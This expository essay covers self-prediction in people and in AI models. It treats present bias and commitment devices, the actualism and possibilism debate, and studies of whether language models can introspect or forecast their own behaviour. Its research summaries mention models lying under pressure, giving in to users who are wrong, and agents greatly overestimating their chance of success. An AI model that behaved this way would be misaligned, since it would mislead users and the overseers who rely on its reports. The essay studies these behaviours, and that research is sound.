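Other groups predict their own behavior better. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2022) estimated a β of about 0.55 for gym attendance, while members' forecasts implied about 0.84, so members expected roughly a third of the bias they had. In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2022) found that payday borrowers put their chance of borrowing again within eight weeks at 70% on average, and 74% did. Borrowers with few recent loans underestimated the chance by about 20 points, while those with more loans were almost exactly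 right. Experience may have taught borrowers more than it taught the students with late assignments because borrowers get a clear reminder each time they return to the lender.

### Predictions that change behaviour

Asking for a prediction can also change the behavior being predicted. In *On the Self-Erasing Nature of Errors of Prediction* (1980), Steven Sherman describes a telephone experiment on volunteering. When callers asked people to spend three hours collecting donations for the American Cancer Society, 4% agreed. Callers asked a second group to predict whether they would agree to such a request, and 48% said they would. When a different caller made the real request a few days later, 31% of this second group agreed.

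The prediction was 44 percentage points too high for people who had not made one, but only 17 points too high for those who had. Making a prediction also changed behavior when the predictions were too low. Students underestimated how readily they would write an essay against their own views, and those who had made a prediction became less willing to write it.

This resembles the earlier example of the runner whose training depends on the forecast, except that forecasting made Sherman's participants more likely to do what they had predicted, and made the runner less likely to. If predicting gym visits makes people go more often, a study that asks for predictions will also make people look more accurate than they would if predicting had no effect.

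Later work suggests that the usual effect is much smaller. In 1987, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues found that 87% of students who had predicted whether they would vote did vote, compared with 62% of the others. *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout* (Smith, Gerber and Orlich, 2003) repeated the test with a larger and more representative group and found no effect. Chantelle Wood and colleagues (2016) combined 116 tests of questions about intentions or future behaviour and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations, roughly enough to raise the share of people doing something from 50% to 60%. A 2015 analysis of randomised health trials by Angela Rodrigues and colleagues found an effect of only 0.09, enough to raise that share from 50% to about 54%.

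### A test of self-knowledge for language models

A language model may correctly predict its own behavior without having any self-knowledge. It was trained on text about AI assistants, so it could predict that it will refuse a dangerous request simply because most assistants would. Its predictions show self-knowledge only if they are more accurate than those of an outsider with the same information. Similarly, a diner's predictions of their own orders have to be more accurate than those of a waiter who remembers the same past orders.

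*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can predict its own responses to hypothetical prompts better than another model can. For example, a model might have to give the second letter of the word it would use to complete a sentence, without first writing the word or any reasoning. The researchers trained Llama 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On sets of prompts that neither had seen in training, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time.

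GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, with 49.4% accuracy against 36.6%. More data did not close the gap in predicting Llama, where GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at around 35% after 10,000 examples. Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without asking it anything more about itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

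A model might predict itself by self-simulation, internally working out the start of its response and then identifying the second letter. This would fit models' failure to predict the length of their response, the name of the main character in a story they would write, or whether a film review they would write was favourable, since these all depend on text too long to work out in a single step. Models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when a user asked if they were sure. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

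An agent that simulates itself to predict one word of its own output is close to making the choice early. A planner mostly needs to predict its choices many steps ahead, which is the kind of prediction that failed.

### The objection from similarity

GPT-4o may have misjudged Llama because the two models differ in design and training data. A model more similar to Llama might have predicted it as well as Llama did. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this possibility in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, using 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

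Song and colleagues took pairs of sentences that differed slightly, one grammatical and one not. For each pair, they measured how much more probability a model assigned to one sentence than the other, and also asked the model which was better English. If a model has special access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match the probabilities of a very similar model. The study found no such advantage. The more similar two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities, and a model's answers matched its own probabilities about as well as this pattern would predict.

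*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models could tell how high their "temperature" had been set. Temperature controls how random a model's text is. The models did no better than chance, and no better than other models judging the same text.

Song and colleagues used models that had not been trained in self-prediction, so their result does not overturn the earlier one. But it does show a gap in the earlier comparison, which had no near-copy of Llama among the outside predictors. This objection matters less for planning than for philosophy, because an agent can use an accurate forecast of its own behaviour even if a near-copy could have made the same forecast.

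### Do models know how they tend to behave?

Most practical questions about a model concern how it tends to behave across many situations. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested such tendencies with nine existing evaluations of behaviors such as lying under pressure, breaking rules and giving in to a user who is wrong. It used twelve models, counting three leading models twice, once with written reasoning and once without.

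The evaluation of giving in, for instance, measured how often a model dropped a correct answer under pressure in each of many school and professional subjects. The model then had to predict these rates. The main score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, which is 1 if the predictions track the differences between subjects perfectly and about 0 if they are useless. The table gives averages over the evaluations and models.

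| Information | Whose behaviour the answer describes | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model itself | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | Capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's record in other cases | The model itself | 0.19 |
| The same record, given to Claude Sonnet 4 | The model under test | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model itself | 0.24 |
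| The exact test items | Capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items, given to the other models | Each of those models itself (averaged) | 0.35 |

More information helped, but asking models about themselves worked only about as well as asking the general question. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance. A model's answers correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27). Averaging the other models' behaviour gave a correlation of 0.53, without asking the model anything.

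These results bear on self-knowledge only where models behave differently from one another. On one evaluation of general knowledge, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model. The share was as high as 97% on evaluations where models act as customer-service agents bound by a policy, but self-predictions were still weak. The models saw only the opening of those conversations, so the difficulty of forecasting a long exchange may partly explain this. After Blandfort and Pawar accounted for how other models behaved, the predictions from exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with behaviour, a faint sign of self-knowledge that came mostly from two of the nine evaluations.

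Naming the model made its answers more flattering. When a high rate of a behavior would be harmful, models working from a description estimated their own rate at 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general. The leading models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones. The estimated gain was 0.02, but the margin of error was wide enough to allow for a modest improvement.

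### Training a model on its own record

Since nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for describing itself correctly, Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on their own measured behaviour. The models learned to predict that behaviour much better, but the training changed it too. On a measure of how readily a model agreed with statements, Gemma-4-31B changed by only 0.05, and its predictions fitted both its old and its new behaviour well. Llama-3.3-70B changed by 0.27, and Blandfort and Pawar conclude that its predictions partly described its behaviour before the training. Another round of training, on a record of the new behaviour, could change the behaviour again, much as each round of retraining changed the card player's policy.

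The skill was also narrow. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated the kind of training Binder and colleagues had used, Llama's accuracy at predicting single responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its descriptions of its general tendencies hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.18 before and 0.19 after. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model already computes something about its next response while reading a prompt, so training only has to connect this to an answer. But the model doesn't compute, at any one moment, how often it gives in to users across a thousand conversations. They offer this explanation as a guess and propose ways to test it.

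In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how an edit to a prompt would change their response. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program for picking random numbers, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When an investigating program renamed two misleading labels, "max" and "min", to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30. A model with a good self-model should be able to predict that the renaming would affect its answer.

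Training on thousands of such experiments made models clearly better at forecasting the results, including on prompts from a different source. A different model did as well after training on the same record, though, so the improvement is not evidence that models have special access to themselves. Karvonen and colleagues note that such forecasts have little use on their own, since anyone with access to the model can make the edit and observe the result. But an agent planning ahead often can't run the test first, and could use the forecast whether or not it came from introspection.

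### Evidence in favour of self-knowledge

Two other studies found that models do have an advantage in predicting themselves. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, gave models four tasks without any special training:

- Predict a particular word, up to the tenth, of a response the model has not yet written.
- Predict which side of a moral dilemma it would choose after reasoning at length.
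- Work out which of five similar questions led to a given response.
- Write clues to a secret word that a fresh copy of itself can guess.

On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. In the dilemma task, GPT-5.2 predicted, without thinking first, what it would choose after thinking. This prediction was closer to its eventual choice than its immediate answer to the dilemma was. Such a prediction would be useful to a planner because it gives some of the benefit of thinking without the computation.

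But the forecast may not involve a self-model. Naphade and colleagues found that asking a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, for a forecast spread its attention more evenly over the text of the dilemma, so it may simply have read the dilemma more carefully. Their comparison between models also did not account for how similar the models were, which is the weakness that Song and colleagues identified.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one of its answers helped an observer predict its answers to related questions. Models' own explanations helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. The advantage also appeared in models that do not reason in writing, so those models were not just repeating written reasoning. However, the other models all came from different families than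 the model whose answer they explained, so a closely related model might have explained the answer equally well.

This is compatible with the weak self-reports in Blandfort and Pawar's study. A model explaining an answer it has just given has that answer in its context, whereas a model asked how often it lies under pressure has to summarise behaviour it has never observed.

### Noticing one's internal state

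Another line of research tests whether models can detect what is happening inside them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the pattern of internal activity that a concept, such as text in capital letters, produces in a model, then added this pattern while the model was doing something else. Lindsey told the model that someone might have inserted a thought and asked whether it detected one. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the insertion and named the concept about 20% of the time. They did so before writing anything that could have revealed the concept.

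Lindsey counts a model's report about its internal state as introspective if it meets four conditions. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, that dependence must be internal to the model, and the model must internally represent the state as its own. The experiments support the first three conditions in some cases, but give only indirect evidence for the fourth. The models still usually failed.

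Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that a model might notice only that something is odd. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without anyone directly altering its internal activity. Four open models often reported an insertion in these trials too, even when the instructions explained the difference. A model that does this may still be detecting something odd, but its report is not reliable evidence that its internal activity was altered. The four models were not the Claude models Lindsey had tested, which outside researchers could not examine in the same way.

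Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own internal activity. A simple classifier that saw only the input words predicted the labels equally well, so the models may not have needed access to that activity.

Locating a disturbance may be easy for a similar reason. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activity while it read one of nine sentences, then asked the model which sentence it was. The finished 32-billion-parameter model answered correctly 89.6% of the time at the best setting. A simple classifier identified the sentence from the model's activity 99.1% of the time. Even with an untrained network with random weights, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. The disturbance leaves a trace that is easy to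 read, so a model can succeed without any general ability to examine itself.

Even a model that reported its internal state perfectly might predict its later choices badly. Similarly, a person can know exactly how keen they feel about the gym today and still misjudge how often they will go next month.

### How AI agents rate their chances

When an agent predicts how it will do on a task, the natural forecast is its chance of success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested such forecasts on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of realistic repairs that change about four files on average. One agent wrote a solution, and a second agent built on the same model read it and estimated the chance that it was correct.

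| Model | Average estimate for finished work | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Errors this large would change many plans. In the earlier choice between a guaranteed 4 and a gamble that yields 10 if it succeeds, an agent with Gemini's figures would value the gamble at 7.7 and take it, although it is worth only 2.2. Stronger models have since replaced all three, so the exact figures may no longer apply.

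The estimates also barely distinguished successful solutions from failed ones. When agents judged finished work, a randomly chosen successful solution had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model; chance would give 50%. Estimates made before any work began did slightly better, at 53% to 64%, although those agents had seen less. This may be because a plausible-looking solution distracts a reviewer from how hard the task was, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be chance.

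Agents became less confident as they worked. Three quarters of the way through, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success had fallen to 17%, below its true success rate. But the estimates fell about as much in attempts that would succeed as in attempts that would fail, so the drop would not have helped anyone decide which attempts to stop.

Kaddour and colleagues got better estimates by telling the reviewer to look for bugs. In one task, an ordinary reviewer judged a one-line addition sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after noticing that another part of the program would omit the new information from its output, and the repair did fail. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered estimates by nearly the same amount for good and bad solutions, and rescaling the original estimates would have corrected the average better.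 For the other two models, estimates fell more for failed solutions, but again the sample was too small to be sure.

Overconfidence also appears outside programming. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, recorded over 18,000 runs in which agents built on Qwen3.5 models worked on tasks in astrophysics and genomics, such as using images to estimate how far away galaxies are. The agents overestimated their scores on average, and the error shrank when they received more information about the task.

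Wiedmann and colleagues ran each setup five times, and in 42% of setups the agent finished in some runs but not in others. In these cases, even an agent that knew its abilities perfectly could have predicted only its probability of finishing, not which runs would finish.

### Training agents to foresee failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried to train this skill directly. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, carried out simulated household tasks described in text and stated at every step how likely it was to succeed in the end. Besides a reward for success, it received a reward for the accuracy of this estimate:

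$$1-(c-Y)^2,$$

where $c$ is the stated probability and $Y$ is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent does best on average by stating its true chance. If that chance is 30%, stating 30% earns 0.79 on average and stating 90% earns only 0.43.

Hathidara compared four variations of this reward, each with an extra term to stop the estimates from collapsing to a single value. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent did not get worse at the tasks. It therefore avoided the worst form of the problem Blandfort and Pawar encountered, in which learning about a behaviour also changes it. This may be because the agent learned from new attempts as its behaviour changed.

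In these tasks, an attempt that has gone on for a long time is usually going badly, so an agent can seem to foresee failure just by tracking the attempt's length. When Hathidara trained the model on recorded attempts instead of live ones, a formula that used only the number of steps and the length of the output predicted success at least as well as the trained agent in two of three environments. For the agent trained on live attempts, Hathidara therefore analyzed the first few steps separately, and compared attempts at different tasks with repeated attempts at the same task.

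Most of the improvement came from recognising difficult tasks. The trained agent could tell from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. It could use its forecasts to hand a difficult task to a person before starting, but they would be a poor guide to whether to abandon an attempt and try again.

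## Whether to plan around one's own expected failures

An agent that foresees some of its failures still has to decide what to do about them. The standard example is Professor Procrastinate. Holly Goldman (now Holly Smith) devised the original case in 1978, and Jackson and Pargetter discussed a version of it in *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986). The professor is invited to review a friend's book. His review would bring out points that other reviewers would miss. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, and the book will get no review. If he declines, someone else will write an adequate one. He could write the review if he accepted, but each day he would choose to do something else.

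Suppose accepting and writing is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and accepting without writing is worth 0. If the professor would write with probability $p$, accepting has an expected value of 10$p$, so he should accept only if $p$ is above one half. If he has kept 30% of such commitments in the past, accepting has an expected value of 3 and he should decline.

This is the same calculation as in the earlier choice between a certain 4 and a risky 10. But the failure would be the professor's own fault, so philosophers disagree about whether he may use it as a reason to decline.

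### What the agent would do and what it could do

According to *actualism*, an agent should choose the option with the best results given what it would actually do afterwards, so Procrastinate should decline. According to *possibilism*, an agent should take a step if it belongs to the best series of acts the agent could perform over the rest of its life, so Procrastinate should accept and then write. In effect, an actualist plans by the value of the policy the agent will follow, while a possibilist plans by the optimal value.

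Actualism is most convincing where only the agent's own interests are at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) recounts Christopher Woodard's example of a nervous flyer who can buy a plane ticket but would not board the plane. Buying the ticket and flying would be best, but hardly anyone would advise this person to buy the ticket. Woodard thinks it would be odd if predicting one's own failure mattered to prudence but not to morality.

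The standard objection to actualism is that it lets people use their own vices as an excuse. Baker, in *Knowing Yourself*, adapts a case about Sarah, who is in the control room of a power plant during an emergency. Holding down a lever would prevent an explosion that would kill everyone. But there is a spider on the lever, and although she could hold on, she would choose to let go and run. If she instead sounds the alarm and leaves at once, half the people will survive. Actualism implies that she should sound the alarm and leave. Baker replies that Sarah can't justify letting half her colleagues die on the grounds that she would otherwise have chosen to let them all die.

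Jackson and Pargetter have a partial answer, because they make each obligation relative to a set of options. Procrastinate should decline if the options are just accepting and declining, but he should accept and write if the options are all the complete courses of action. He can't do both, but he can still avoid doing wrong. If he accepted and wrote, he would have had no obligation to decline, because that obligation depends on it being true that he wouldn't write if he accepted.

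On this answer, what someone should do depends on how the options are divided up. Suppose a man can go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, and would kill someone if he didn't gamble. If the options are gambling and not gambling, he should gamble, although going to work would be better. The answer also gives Procrastinate two verdicts and no way to choose between them when he replies to the invitation.

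Possibilists start from the fact that Procrastinate can write the review, since he has a vice and not a compulsion. As Baker puts it, "No one ever said ought implies is likely to." If people had no duty to do what they were unlikely to do, the least reliable people would have the fewest duties.

But a possibilist who knows that Procrastinate won't write the review must still hold that he should accept, however much harm the missing review would do. Possibilists reply that he has an unconditional obligation to accept and write, but also a conditional obligation to decline, given that he won't write. A friend may therefore be right to advise him to decline, even though the advice is strictly false. Fred Feldman compares this to a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right.

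This is a reasonable account of what to blame Procrastinate for. As a guide to planning, it supports most of the actualist's position, since the obligation that takes his forecast into account is the obligation to decline.

Possibilism can also excuse people from working on their faults. Apathetic Andy can play video games or read some moral philosophy tonight, and either way he can give his spare money to charity tomorrow. He would give the money only if he did the reading first. Possibilism still permits him to play video games, because both plans would be equally good if he carried them out.

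### How the stakes change the verdict

Neither objection is equally troubling in every case. If the best, second-best and worst results are worth $a$, $b$ and $c$, attempting the best course has the higher expected value when

$$p>\frac{b-c}{a-c}.$$

In *Probabilism*, Cohen and Timmerman vary a medical example to show how the stakes affect whether an agent should begin a plan she may not finish. Stella can cure a patient with two injections, but she might not give the second. In one version, the first injection alone would kill him, and curing him is only slightly better than leaving him ill. If a cure is worth 10, no treatment 9 and the first injection alone 0, she should begin only if she is more than 90% likely to finish. In another version, the illness will kill him tomorrow unless she cures him, so he has little to lose. If no treatment is therefore worth only 1, she should begin if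 she is more than 10% likely to finish.

Cohen and Timmerman conclude that the agent should maximise expected value. They also argue that if people are free, there is no fact about what they would freely do later, only a probability. On this view, actualists and possibilists both make the mistake of stipulating in their examples that the agent would definitely fail.

A planner can use the probabilities without accepting this account of freedom, but the worry about excuses remains. If Procrastinate has only a 1% chance of writing, he can still write, yet his own vice makes declining the option with the higher expected value.

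### What present intentions can settle

*Securitism* is a compromise between the two views. Under it, the agent should choose the best course of action that its present intentions can secure, and treat as fixed only the later behaviour that those intentions cannot change. Goldman proposed a version in the same 1978 essay, and Douglas Portmore and Jacob Ross later developed others.

Goldman's driving example shows why an agent shouldn't treat everything it will do as fixed. Jones is in a tunnel behind a slow truck. She is about to change lanes illegally without accelerating, which will disrupt traffic. If she treats the lane change as fixed, she should accelerate, because that would disrupt traffic less. If she treats her failure to accelerate as fixed, she should stay in her lane. If she acts on both conclusions, she will accelerate in her lane and hit the truck. She controls both her lane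 and her speed now, so she should compare combinations of the two and choose to stay in her lane without accelerating.

Whether Procrastinate should accept depends on why he wouldn't write. If he wouldn't write only because his acceptance would be a false promise, but would write if he now sincerely decided to, he should accept and write. If he would abandon even a sincere decision, he should decline.

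Under securitism, therefore, people who merely intend to behave badly lose the excuse, but people whose vices are strong enough to defeat their present intentions keep it. *Actualism Has Control Issues* (Cohen and Timmerman, 2016) criticises actualism for treating some facts about an agent's conduct differently from others that the agent controls equally well. A securitist can avoid this criticism only with a good account of control.

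That account is hard to give. Portmore counts an outcome as securable only if the agent could bring it about with attitudes it is permissible to have. Someone who would eat a healthy dinner tonight only if he irrationally believed his life depended on it therefore cannot secure that outcome. What an agent controls also changes with time. In a case like one of Ross's, kidnappers will corrupt Sally's character through no fault of hers. The best result she can secure now is that she kills one person in five years instead of two, but when the time comes she will be able to kill nobody. Portmore's view permits the killing at the time she plans it but forbids it at the time she would carry it out. Ross therefore requires an agent to do the best it can at every time, treating as fixed only what is outside its control at that time.

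Control may also be a matter of degree. Suppose a firm resolution would raise Procrastinate's chance of writing from 30% to 60%. He still can't guarantee that he'll write the review, but accepting with the resolution is worth 6, which is better than declining. To plan well, he needs to know how often he follows through with a resolution and how often he does without one.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

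Economists study the same problem in people whose preferences change as a choice approaches. Robert Strotz analysed it in the 1950s, and Peter Hammond later contrasted naive with sophisticated choice. A *naive* chooser picks the plan that looks best now and ignores the coming change. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts the change and picks the best plan they will actually carry out. McClennen added the *resolute* chooser, who adopts the best plan and carries it out despite the change.

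Suppose that writing the review takes effort worth 12 on the day and brings benefits worth 22 later, for a net value of 10. Procrastinate gives later costs and benefits half the weight of immediate ones, a stronger present bias than the one Augenblick and Rabin measured for transcription tasks. When the invitation arrives, the effort and the benefits both lie in the future, so he halves them both and still prefers writing (5) to declining (2.5). On the day itself, writing is worth

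$$-12+0.5\times 22=-1,$$

which is worse than the 0 he gets by not writing. The table shows what each kind of chooser does, with results valued as they were before the bias took effect.

| Chooser | Reply to the invitation | On the day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Accepts, expecting to write | Does not write | 0 |
| Sophisticated | Declines, expecting not to write | Has nothing to write | 5 |
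| Resolute | Accepts, expecting to write | Writes anyway | 10 |

The naive and the sophisticated professor have the same preferences. Collins explains in *Sophisticated present bias* that such people differ only in how they reason. The naive one plans forward from today, while the sophisticated one foresees the bias. Sophistication seems to be rare. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated* reports an experiment in which most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive, and very few were sophisticated.

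The resolute professor does best, but it is debatable whether his choice on the day is rational. McClennen and David Gauthier argue that rationality means following the way of deliberating that best serves one's concerns, even when it requires an act that does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) tests this against Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that would make you ill for a day. You would have the money before it was time to drink, so drinking would gain you nothing. Knowing this, you may be unable to form the intention. Gauthier and McClennen hold that a rational person who was right to adopt the plan would drink the toxin, which many philosophers find absurd.

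Bratman gives a narrower reason for keeping a plan, namely that the agent would later regret abandoning it. This reason applies to the unwritten review but not to the toxin, since someone who already has the million would hardly regret avoiding a day of illness.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman think resolve matters less than these arguments suggest. Someone who takes a break from writing a memo can always surf the web for one more second and still finish. They have to stop in time, but not at a moment fixed by an earlier plan. Procrastinate might likewise write on enough days without keeping to a schedule.

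Even if resolute choice is rational, an agent can't become resolute just by accepting the argument for it. When the invitation arrives, a naive professor and a resolute one make the same choice and expect the same result. Procrastinate could tell which one he is only from his record of keeping plans under similar temptation. If he has kept 30% of such plans, he should value accepting at 3, whatever he thinks rationality requires.

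### Commitment devices

A sophisticated chooser can get more than 5 by using a *commitment device*, an arrangement made in advance that changes the later choice by adding an incentive or removing an option. Suppose Procrastinate arranges a fine of 2, payable on the day if he hasn't written. Not writing then gives him −2 and writing gives him −1, so he writes and gets the full 10 without paying the fine.

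*Dynamic Choice* gives the example of a worker who always means to save for retirement but spends the money each month. A scheme at work starts taking contributions next month, charges a penalty for withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. The worker gives up nothing today by joining, so present bias doesn't stop them from joining. Someone who hates breaking promises could instead promise a friend to save. Odysseus used physical restraint rather than an incentive when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

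Choosing a device requires a fairly accurate self-model. A naive professor sees no need for one, and a professor who slightly underestimates his bias may choose one that is too weak. If he thinks he gives later benefits 54% of full weight, he expects writing to be worth −12 + 0.54 × 22 = −0.12 on the day, and concludes that a fine of 0.5 will be enough to make him write. Writing is actually worth −1 to him that day, so he pays the fine instead and ends up with −0.5, while the naive professor, who also didn't write but had set no fine, gets 0.

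The bias that makes the device necessary can also discourage Procrastinate from buying it. The device raises his result by 5, but that gain comes later. If he has to pay for the device today, his bias makes the gain seem worth only 2.5.

### Responsibility for predicted conduct

Someone who fines their later self treats that self rather like an unreliable employee. Baker calls this inauthentic, because it treats one's own agency as "a foreign object". But Baker also thinks it is sometimes plainly necessary, and concludes that ordinary moral views about such cases contradict each other.

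In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White tries to separate acceptable uses of self-prediction from evasive ones. Suppose a friend comes into some money and says he will probably gamble it away. He agrees that saving it would be better, but insists he is only making a prediction. He seems to be avoiding a decision that is his to make. Marušić, whose marathon runner example came up earlier, calls it *epistemic evasion* when people settle what they will do by looking at the evidence when they should look at the reasons for and against doing it.

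According to White, predicting your own free conduct is not always evasive. Suppose you want to call your mother on Mother's Day, but past calls suggest that you will end up saying something cruel. You could send an email instead. In predicting the cruelty, you accept that no decision you make now about how to behave on the call will reliably prevent it. You don't deny that you would choose the words and be to blame for them. White thinks you should probably send the email.

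Some predictions do serve as excuses, however. Pierre has just heard a friend's embarrassing secret. He is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly tell this one eventually, so he decides to tell it now, while it will make him popular. Suppose keeping the secret for good is worth 10, telling it now is worth 2, and telling it later is worth 0. If Pierre has a 10% chance of keeping it, trying to do so has an expected value of only 1, which is less than the 2 he gets from telling it now.

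White rules this out with an *anti-opportunism constraint*. When an agent expects to fail at the best course, it may choose a second-best course only for reasons that don't also count against the best one. Keeping the secret would mean giving up the popularity, so Pierre may not count popularity as a reason to tell. Without the popularity, telling now is worth 0 and trying to keep the secret is worth 1. If Pierre instead expected to blurt the secret out later, when it would do his friend more harm, he could tell it now to limit the damage, because protecting his friend's reputation is not a reason against keeping the secret. The constraint also permits the email, because sparing your mother's feelings is also a reason to call and be kind.

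The constraint can change what Procrastinate should do. Suppose that 3 of the 5 points for declining come from the other reviewer's work, and 2 come from a fee that he can earn only if he declines. Under the constraint, he can count the 3 but not the 2, so he should accept if his chance of writing is above 30%, rather than above 50%. If his chance is 40%, he should accept under White's rule, even though declining has the higher expected value.

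If Pierre follows the rule, he will probably betray his friend anyway, and without becoming popular. White accepts such bad outcomes because the alternative is to treat one's disloyalty as a lucky opportunity. The rule also requires different kinds of reasons that can conflict. White notes that it would exclude nothing if all reasons came from a single value, such as total happiness. It would therefore not help an agent that only maximises one reward signal.

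White also considers Patty, who is giving up smoking but keeps a nearly full packet of cigarettes because it would save her $10 if she relapsed. Saving money doesn't conflict with quitting, so the constraint permits her to keep the packet, but keeping it seems to undermine her attempt. White suggests that agents should perhaps give less weight to the costs of failure when an act would help them succeed, but is unsure whether this needs a separate rule. Comparing expected values may be enough. If Patty has an 80% chance of relapsing, throwing the packet away costs her $8 on average. If quitting is worth $10,000 to her, she should throw it away as long as this raises her chance of success by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

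White's account therefore allows an agent with limited control over its later self to predict its own failures, but restricts what it may gain from those predictions. The agent may use its track record to limit harm. If the stakes are high enough, it should also attempt things it will probably not finish. In White's example, a criminal outside a police station may have good reason to go in even though he expects to lose his nerve and leave without confessing.

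### One agent with two questions

Many philosophers follow Kant in treating prediction and decision as separate standpoints that a person cannot properly combine. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues that the two do not conflict. Someone who expects to lose a match has answered the question of whether they will lose, using evidence such as the opponent's strength. Someone who decides to throw the match has answered the question of whether to lose, using reasons such as a bribe. These are different questions, and the same person can consider both at once.

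Hieronymi's main evidence is a set of happy cases, in which people predict that they will do what they think they should. Suppose your closest friend is certain that you will decide to adopt a child, and you trust your friend's judgement. You may then be certain too, but still have to work through the reasons before you decide. Your growing enthusiasm as you do so confirms that your friend was right. An opponent could reply that you are certain only of a later decision, and must put that certainty aside when you make it. Hieronymi sees no need to put it aside, though the reply matters mainly to the earlier dispute about predicting a present choice.

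The happy cases also show that an outcome can be certain and still be within one's control. Someone may be certain to marry their partner, but the wedding still depends on their decision. By contrast, a person with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of a fatal illness that no decision can change. The outcome is uncertain, but the person can only plan around it. Being able to predict a choice is therefore not a reason to treat it as beyond one's control.

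Procrastinate's problem is that he expects to do one thing and thinks he should do another, not that he predicts his own behavior. Hieronymi calls this disunity a defect of agency and an ordinary kind of weakness of will. The best remedy is usually a strategy that still achieves the original aim, such as a side bet on finishing the review. Similarly, a parent who thinks a baby should be left to cry, but expects to give in, can leave the house and let their partner take over. If no such strategy is available, Procrastinate should decline. Accepting with renewed determination would be irresponsible, because his friend would bear much of the risk.

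Hieronymi agrees with White that Pierre shouldn't betray his friend for popularity, but explains the mistake differently. In the version where Pierre tells the secret early to limit the damage, he also treats his own weakness as a reason, and does nothing wrong. When he tells it for popularity, his mistake is to act now on considerations that he thinks would be bad reasons for telling it later. An agent planning around a failure should therefore act only on reasons it would want to act on if it could rely on itself.

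On this account, an agent with limited control may treat a later choice as fixed when it plans, but only until it has to make that choice. Suppose Procrastinate has accepted the invitation and it is now the day to write the review. Writing it has a value of 10, compared with 0 for not writing it. His 30% record, which was a good reason to decline the invitation, is no reason to leave the review unwritten.
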